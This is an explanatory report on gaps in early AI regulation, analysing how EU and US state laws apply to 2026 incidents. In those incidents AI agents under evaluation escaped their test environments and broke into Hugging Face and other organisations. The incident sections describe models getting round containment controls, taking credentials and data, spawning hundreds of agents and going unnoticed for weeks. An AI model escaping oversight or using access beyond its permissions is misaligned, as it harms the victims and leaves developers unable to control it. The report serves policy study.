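# AI systems outside the rules: gaps in early AI regulation, and how governments find, reach and stop what falls through them

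## What AI rules exist and why they leave gaps

AI regulation consists of the laws, executive orders and formal commitments that govern how companies and public bodies build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it is recent. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, dates from 2024, and large parts of it do not yet apply. In 2025, California and New York passed the first US state laws on the most capable models. Each legislature wrote rules for its own territory and used its own definitions, so some AI systems fall under no rule and others fall under rules that no authority can enforce. The governance gap consists of the AI systems that could cause serious harm but that no authority can both lawfully and practically control.

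An official responding to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 would have run into this gap twice. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed that an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a long task on its own) had breached some of its systems. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent ran on. The programmer Simon Willison, who assembled the public documents, notes that OpenAI came forward as the source on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models had been taking an internal test of hacking ability and had got round the controls that isolated them from the internet. A research model that OpenAI used only in-house was mainly responsible.

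For five days, the public record showed the attack but did not identify an operator. After that the difficulty was legal, because the EU's rules mainly cover products and OpenAI had never offered this model to customers. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that lawyers disagree about whether the European Commission's powers extend to a model still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, one Commission official took a middle position, saying that the Commission will not apply the AI Act during testing but that the Act becomes applicable once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The Commission may soon have to defend that reading, because Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it plans formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027 against OpenAI and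 Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during separate tests.

### Basic concepts

A developer is the company, state body or person that trains a model. An operator is whoever runs the model and can switch it off. OpenAI was both in July, but the developer and operator can easily be different, because a trained model is a large file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. When anyone can download the weights, the model is called open-weight, and its developer can no longer withdraw it.

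Much of what the law covers depends on placing on the market and training compute. Placing on the market means making a model or system commercially available in the EU for the first time, which usually triggers duties under the AI Act. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within its own organisation without offering it to customers, does not clearly trigger them. US state laws rely more on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This number is written as a power of ten, so 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

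Regulatory arbitrage is the often lawful practice of arranging where or how one carries out an activity so that a weaker rule, or none, applies to it. A covert project is AI development that someone hides from an authority that would restrict it or want to know about it. Governments look for such projects, and check on each other, through verification, which means using technical tools, inspections or intelligence to establish whether a party is keeping to an agreed rule. Many laws are also written to have extraterritorial reach, which means applying to people or companies outside the territory of the state that made them. A holdout state is one that declines to join an agreement or adopt comparable rules.

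Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operator's intentions and the operator cannot readily stop it. In the July incident, the models acted against OpenAI's intentions, but whether this was a loss of control depends on how fast OpenAI could have halted them once it knew what they were doing. For such cases, some governments have, or want, the power to issue an emergency order, which is a binding instruction to restrict or stop a system at once, before ordinary procedure has run.

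### The rules as they stood in December 2026

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the EU dates as they stand after the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists the dates for the US states.

| Regime | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Binding | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
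| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Binding but postponed | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding once in force | Starts 1 January 2027, registration already open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding once in force | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |
| US federal pre-release testing | Voluntary | Operating under an executive order of June 2026 |
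| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines |
| China | Binding, through separate measures | Rules on public generative AI services since August 2023, no general AI statute |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | Existing regulators apply existing law in their own fields |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding on states that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024, takes effect after five ratifications |

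The EU regime is the broadest. Its "high-risk" category covers systems for recruitment, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, have separate duties on documentation, copyright and training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, the power to investigate, inspect and impose periodic penalties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the office's wider powers to those of competition regulators.

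The US state laws are lighter and similar to one another. They require large developers to report critical safety incidents and publish a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. Illinois also requires independent audits. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. New York caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large".

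The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Under the June order, companies may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By September the White House had not published the framework for these tests, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results or who took part. On 29 September leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside audits. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump described it as morally binding. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier models (the most capable models), was still under revision on 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues'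 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

China's 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research that isn't offered to that public. The Council of Europe convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, so two states could ratify it and still regulate developers quite differently.

### Why young regimes leave gaps

Legislation takes years, while AI capabilities change in months. The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI by its use, so it treated a tool for screening job applicants as risky but not a spam filter. This left out general-purpose models, which have no single use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned of the omission in August 2021. Risto Uuk, who works at the institute, recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation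 Matters* (Uuk, 2026) that negotiators fixed it by giving such models their own rules in the final deal of December 2023. Even so, more than five years passed between the first proposal and the first day on which the Commission could fine a general-purpose developer.

Legislators trying to keep up with AI can tie a law too closely to a recent technique. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its low-cost R1 model in January 2025, a draft of New York's RAISE Act named distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, observes that this clause, which New York later dropped, would have missed equally capable small models built with another technique.

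Regulators also know much less than developers do. They learn of an accident inside a laboratory mostly from the laboratory's own report. In May 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the report that the Act required. The duty to report is also new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had imposed one for general-purpose AI. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

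There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so legislators use quantities that a developer can calculate in advance. The EU presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York start at 10²⁶ and keep their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, the EU's strict tier covers about eighteen models and the state laws cover three. Both counts are probably too low, since companies seldom publish their training compute, but the ratio gives an idea of how many models a tenfold higher threshold can exclude.

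A hypothetical model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train would fall in the EU's strict tier but outside the California and New York laws. A hypothetical company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP but earned $400 million a year would have to file incident reports in New York and publish a basic transparency report. It would not have to provide a safety framework, register with the state or submit a summary of the risks of its internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out which duties apply to which companies. Revenue measures how easily a company can afford to comply and has little to do with what its model can do. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it targeted. The law he signed a year later kept the compute threshold and added the revenue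 test.

Legislators often add exemptions or drop requirements to get a bill passed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully and would have put duties on the owners of computing clusters. None of its successors in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains the shutdown requirement. CSIS reports that New York legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections from RAISE after fierce opposition, and that California legislators added an outside-evaluator duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. Industry opposition does not always succeed, since Illinois kept its audits. Other exemptions protect governments. New York's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, excludes risk from the federal government's lawful activity, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

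Even without an exemption, a duty can exist for some time before anyone can punish a breach of it. Developers of general-purpose AI had obligations in the EU for a year before the Commission could fine them, and both the RubyGems and the Hugging Face incidents happened during that year. Any penalty case over either incident will probably have to address this timing. The Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties indefinitely.

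Lastly, a state mostly cannot enforce its laws outside its borders, even when those laws cover foreign companies. The AI Act applies to companies anywhere that place a model on the EU market. New York's law applies to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in the state, wherever they have their headquarters. Collecting a fine is harder when the company has no office, staff or assets in the jurisdiction. In an opinion piece, *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that offshore developers of open models face no meaningful consequence for ignoring EU rules, and that regulators cannot check what such developers declare about themselves. The piece appeared in April 2026, more than three months before the Commission could fine such developers, so the claim remains largely untested. Politics limits enforcement further. Trump has accused the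 EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and some governments, including Argentina's, try to attract developers by promising light regulation.

### Five ways of being outside the rules

These causes leave systems outside the rules in five ways, each of which calls for a different response from an official.

- A system is exempt by text when the law's own words leave it out. The European Commission gives two examples from the AI Act: research, development and prototyping before release, and systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Only an amendment, or a narrower reading of the exemption, brings such a system in.
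- A system is below a threshold when the law covers its kind but not its size, or not its developer's size. Some authorities can reach down to it. The Commission may designate a model under 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk.
- A system is located elsewhere when its developer, its operator or the chips that run it are beyond the authority's practical reach. Chinese developers, for instance, rented computing power on restricted US chips through data centres in third countries, a loophole that the US Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule on 16 November 2026. The authority needs leverage over something the developer wants, or help from another state.
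- A system is hidden when the law applies and the authority does not know that the system exists. Someone has to find it before any legal power is of use.
- A system is without an identifiable operator when its effects are visible but nobody can say who runs it, as with the Hugging Face attacker between 16 and 21 July. An order to stop then has no addressee.

A system can fall outside the rules in several ways at once. OpenAI's research model had no publicly known operator for five days and, on one reading of the AI Act, was exempt as research the whole time. The classification also does not separate lawful from unlawful conduct. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for behaviour that may be technically permissible under the AI Act but defeats its purpose, and classifies its forms. Exemptions, thresholds and location leave room for avoision, but concealing a project from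 an authority entitled to know about it is generally a plain breach.

### The case for regulating late

Some people do not regard these gaps as failures. The philosopher of technology David Collingridge argued in 1980 that nobody can foresee a young technology's harms well enough to regulate it properly, and that by the time the harms are clear, the technology is hard to change. People who favour late regulation would rather accept that difficulty than regulate early, because early rules rest on guesses. A wrong guess is hard to undo once companies have built compliance departments around the rule and agencies have hired staff to enforce it.

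Recent events partly support them. The EU set August 2026 as the start date for its high-risk duties before there were technical standards to tell companies how to comply. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, and many national authorities were late as well. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the lawyer Joerg Heidrich called the original timetable practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement gave people more time without correcting either fault. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one based on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained, in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), that the new version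 removes important safety and testing requirements. The Colorado case can support either side, because the state may have corrected an early mistake or may have given in to pressure. xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the first version.

Some gaps are deliberate. A developer can hardly find out whether a model can break into computer systems without letting it try somewhere, and a law that treated every experiment as a product launch would discourage the tests that reveal danger. That is a good reason to exempt research, but a weaker one to exempt experiments that reach other people's computers. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, told Soares that he wants clearer rules and deterrent fines for such cases rather than a ban on research. The Act also deliberately left the detailed duties of general-purpose AI developers to a code of practice,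 a choice Uuk defends. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft the code, and it is easier to revise than a statute.

The argument for waiting assumes that someone is learning in the meantime and can act on what they learn. The EU's power to designate a smaller model meets that condition fairly well. California considered a similar but weaker measure for SB 53, under which the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers and the legislature would then have had to pass a new law to cover them. The final text left it out. The FRONTIER Act raised the worry that a federal law would stop states from responding. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to its three-year bar on state rules, saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

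The case for delay seems strongest for detailed technical requirements, where the EU's missing standards show the risk of moving early. It is much weaker for duties to report incidents and answer an authority's questions. These duties cost comparatively little and are easy to repeal, and without them a government that delays has no reliable way to learn when it needs to act.

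## Deciding whether a system falls under a law

An official who wants to act on an AI system needs a law that covers it. For the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, five questions settle the matter, and it is easiest to ask them in this order:

1. Is it a kind of model that the law covers?
2. Does the law cover its developer?
3. Has anyone done the thing that triggers the duties, such as releasing the model?
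4. Does an exemption apply?
5. Does the law reach the place?

A system that fails any one of a law's tests for coverage normally falls outside that law, though another law may still apply. Model size and company revenue are matters of fact, so an official who can get the figures can often use them to settle a case. But triggers and exemptions depend on wording that lawyers still dispute.

### Covered models and developers

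The AI Act has two tiers of general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, Commission guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 51 presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users. The Act presumes a large effect on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

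California's SB 53 covers only "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it counts the compute used in later fine-tuning toward that total. New York adopted much the same definition when it amended the RAISE Act. Neither state can designate a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and applies no revenue test. In California, anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue would therefore count as large if its parent company had $2 billion. An independent laboratory that grew from $300 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028 and would have only the lighter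 duties until then.

Fine-tuning complicates who counts as a model's developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Similarly, a person is a frontier developer under SB 53 only if they themselves used the required amount of compute. A small firm can therefore remove the safeguards from a powerful model, which takes very little compute, without becoming its developer under either law.

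### Triggering acts

The AI Act grew out of EU product law, and its duties mostly begin when a product reaches someone. Duties for a general-purpose model begin when it is placed on the market, which includes offering it as a free download. An AI system is a model together with the software that lets people use it or lets it act. Its duties can begin when it is placed on the market or when it is "put into service", which means supplied for first use, either to a customer or for the developer's own use in the EU. Models already on the market when the general-purpose duties began in August 2025 have a transition period, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, so two models from one company can have different duties on the same day.

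In California, training a model is enough to bring a developer under the law, so a large developer must have a safety framework even if it has released nothing. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk, by default every three months. The only further requirement on release is the transparency report. The RAISE Act follows this design. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, contrasts these laws with the AI Act, which never states that internal models fall within its scope.

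### Exemptions

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a military surveillance system comes under the Act if a police force starts using it for ordinary policing. The exclusion refers only to systems, not general-purpose models, so a developer that sells the same model to a defence ministry and to the public keeps its duties for the model. The two US state laws have no specific military exemption, but California and New York both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

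The AI Act has two research exemptions that are easy to confuse. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and this exemption can last for the model's whole life. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model, but only before the model reaches the market or enters service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a limit that matters for the incidents of summer 2026. New York exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research, and California has no general research exemption.

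The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties but not all. They do not have to draw up technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and as Arab48 notes, they lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk. An open-weight model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, so a ban on commercial use disqualifies it. Neither California nor New York gives open-source developers a comparable exemption.

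### Territorial reach

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models reach foreign companies that offer them in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic. For AI systems, the Act also covers developers and users in other countries if people in the EU use the system's output. California's SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, has no clause requiring a link with the state, so its reach depends on the general limits of a state's authority over conduct elsewhere. Those limits hardly matter for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Even when a law covers a distant company, the authority may still be unable to make it obey.

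### Six invented cases

The table applies the five questions to six invented cases and treats the RAISE Act as already in force.

| Case | EU AI Act | California and New York | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and gives it only to its own staff, some of them in Dublin | Disputed | Covered in California, and in New York if the company builds or runs it partly there | Whether internal use triggers the Act |
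| A company in Asia trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and puts the weights online for anyone, including EU users | Covered, with systemic-risk duties | Outside | Training compute |
| A European company sells a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Basic duties only, unless the Commission designates it | Outside | Designation |
| A firm of six people uses 10²² FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and sells the result | The firm has duties only for the system it sells | The firm is outside | Who used the compute |
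| A contractor builds a targeting system that only an army uses | Exempt | Outside, unless the contractor trained a frontier model | Exclusive military use |
| An agent attacks a hospital in the EU and nobody knows who runs it | Cannot be decided yet | Cannot be decided yet | Identity of the model and its operator |

Although it is free, the model from Asia has heavier duties than the European company's commercial one, because its size disqualifies it from the open-source relief. The European model is the hardest case for the Commission, which would need evidence of the model's capabilities before designating it. The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send the Commission a formal alert about such a model. The attack on the hospital may well involve a covered model, but the official cannot answer the opening question until someone identifies the model.

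### What happened in summer 2026

OpenAI dates the first unauthorised internet access in its incident to 26 May, during training runs for research models that it did not plan to release. One internal team noticed some of this access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how far it went. OpenAI rebuilt the affected software by 8 July, and the models were back on the internet the same day. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests that day. It connected the activity to Hugging Face's disclosure on 20 July and made the incident public on 21 July.

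The alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face and 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. OpenAI acted quickly once its security team understood what was happening. The 54 days matter more in judging whether this was a loss of control, because for most of that time the people who could have stopped the models did not know that they needed to.

The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI (2026) added in an update on 28 July that the models had used four accounts on four other services. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), two OpenAI models had generated more than 700 agents. Fortune (2026) reported that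 Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a US laboratory's model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so the company switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar cases on 23 July and to stop all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, of which six had reached the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, code Claude had put online ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing,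 so a victim could have gone about three months without knowing of the attack. OpenAI's models had exploited software flaws to get out of their test environment, whereas a configuration mistake had left Claude's open to the internet.

Both companies told the Commission before they went public, according to officials quoted by The Indian Express on 31 July. But the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, as Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, admitted in November. She told ECO and other outlets that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. OpenAI never formally reported the RubyGems case. It did send an incident report about a German website that its agents had hijacked in the spring. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this on 7 September, after Reuters had reported the hijacking, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent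 EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The AI Office has another possible source in its secure channel for whistleblowers, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes.

### Whether EU law covers a test

For OpenAI's research model, three of the five questions are fairly easy to answer. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, so its training almost certainly used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI is clearly a developer, and the break-in affected Hugging Face customers in the EU. The other two questions, about the trigger and the research exemption, are disputed.

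Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. The Act's text strongly supports this reading. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research before placing them on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the Act, also complained that the law does not apply to research and testing and asked for that to change, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. Their reading is more persuasive because they have no interest in protecting OpenAI.

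The Commission disagrees. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AFP, in a report carried by Boursorama, that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. This goes somewhat further than the anonymous official's statement that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could after an escape. In practice, the two positions would probably lead to enforcement in the same cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

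The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but the Commission still needs a basis for it in the text. One possible basis is the exception for real-world testing. An agent that is attacking a live company has left the laboratory, so arguably the exemption no longer protects it. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data. That definition describes a planned trial, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside the laboratory. Another possible basis is the duty to notify the Commission of a large model. This duty can arise before training ends, so the Act does regulate development to some extent, although it contains little about models that the developer will never release.

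A more promising route is to apply the law to GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the research model. Sol also took part, copying some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and OpenAI distinguished it from the "pre-release" model. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, an exemption for testing before release cannot cover it. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from developing and using those models, as well as from selling them. This is consistent with what sources told Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The same approach could work for Anthropic, whose incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The Commission would have to establish which of these models were on the EU market on the day of each attack.

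Scannell's reading fits the wording better for a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, and the Commission's does for models already on sale. A case based on Sol would probably be smaller, because the research model did most of the damage.

### Models that a company only uses itself

A test lasts days or weeks, but a company can use a model internally for much longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and a developer might keep a model to itself permanently to build better models with it. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the AI Act can cover such internal deployment.

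Under the EU AI Act, a developer puts a system into service even if it supplies the system only for its own use in the EU. By this argument, a US company that gives its Paris staff an in-house coding agent has triggered the Act. Pistillo adds that the Act covers anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, and foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A research system running in California would therefore be covered if the company's Dublin office used its results.

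For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, so covering models used internally takes a further step. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Under that recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful work inside a company without tools and permissions, which make it part of a system, so most internally deployed models would be covered. The Commission's guidelines also support this reading, since they list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market.

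Pistillo reads the research exemptions narrowly. On this reading, the Article 2(8) exemption ends when the developer deploys the model internally, and Article 2(6) exempts only models whose sole purpose is scientific research. Recital 25 separates scientific research from research aimed at products, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo therefore borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats research as scientific if it takes place on a small scale and under controlled conditions. By analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, to study that fault, would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's own training methods would not. Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models, it would cover weaker internal systems but miss the most capable ones.

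Pistillo raises several good objections. Recital 97 also states that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A coding agent that writes much of a company's software might be essential to its products, but a research prototype probably is not.

A deeper objection is that, under EU case law, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on this principle to reject a broad reading of the research exemption based on another recital. An opponent can use it against Recital 97, because the article on scope omits putting a model into service and the recital seems to add it back. If a court decided that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, Pistillo's argument for covering models would succeed.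 If the court decided that the recital added a new trigger, that argument would lose its main support, but the argument for covering systems would still stand.

The analogy with chemicals is also open to doubt. Pistillo concedes that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work. Apollo Research's summary of the argument, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), accepts that the Commission may choose a wider definition. Each of Pistillo's routes also requires some use in the EU, so a company that kept both the model and its results in the United States would stay outside the Act.

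Pistillo's case is therefore strong for an agent that staff in Europe use every day and weaker for a model that stays in a US research team. It helps the Commission little in the Hugging Face dispute. Pistillo reads tests before any deployment as exempt, so the Commission would have to show that OpenAI was already using the research model for other work with a link to the EU. OpenAI has disclosed that it restricted the model "from research access" after the incident. This suggests that researchers had been able to use it, but the disclosure doesn't show where they were or what they used it for.

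### The Commission's requests and the planned probes

The AI Office first used its new powers in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

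Accounts differ on when the Commission asked about the incidents themselves. Euronews reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg also puts the Commission's questions about the break-ins in October. But Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the earlier requests had been general, and that the Commission sent specific questions on 6 November about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. There may have been two rounds. If Virkkunen's account is complete, the Commission waited more than three months after the companies' first briefings before it formally asked for a full count.

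The requests are easier to defend in court than the Commission's view of testing. Both companies have other models on the EU market, and Punto Informatico notes that both have signed the code of practice, which commits them to reporting incidents. The AI Office can therefore question them about how they manage risk whether or not the research models are covered. A company that refuses to answer, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined for that alone. Any such breach would also date from after 2 August, so it would not matter that the Commission had no power to fine anyone in July.

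The formal proceedings that Bloomberg reported for December or January could end in a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission confirmed to Bloomberg only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Other companies have reason to watch the outcome, since Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that agents had also got out of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

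### The same events under US law

California's law avoids most of this argument, because SB 53 was in force in July and expressly covers internal use. It required OpenAI's safety framework to address the risk of its own models getting round its oversight. The duty to report incidents is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer to escape control. Nobody reported injuries or damage on that scale at Hugging Face. The remaining ground, deception, counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models got round its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived anyone. So a state's law can cover a model without clearly entitling the state to a report when that model attacks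 another company.

Older laws without a compute threshold may fill part of this gap. Bot Mutiny lists a report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. It also lists a lawsuit in which a legal nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, a claim that OpenAI calls completely without merit. A hacking law applies to a break-in whether or not anyone has placed a model on a market. But California's statute punishes people who knowingly enter a computer system without permission, and no one at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

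## Judging whether developers can escape by moving

A developer that is plainly covered by a law may be able to rearrange its business so that the law no longer applies, or convince legislators that it will do so. People use the term regulatory arbitrage for moving a headquarters, training models in another country, keeping a product out of Europe, or merely threatening to leave. Different moves avoid different laws. The EU AI Act, for example, still covers a company that moves from Paris to Singapore if it sells its model in the EU, but may not cover one that stays in Paris and sells nothing in the EU.

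| Move | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Relocating the company | Headquarters, senior staff, money and model weights go abroad soon after a rule passes | Lower taxes, easier visas, a merger |
| Placing compute abroad | Chips and leases shift to a country just outside a rule's reach, and shift again when the rule changes | Faster access to electricity, nearby customers |
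| Withholding products | A model comes out late, or never, in the strict market only, and the company blames a particular rule | Missing translations, too few chips, an unfinished product |
| Threatening to leave | Lobbyists make the threat, legislators weaken the bill, and the company had no workable plan to go | Legislators changed their minds for other reasons |

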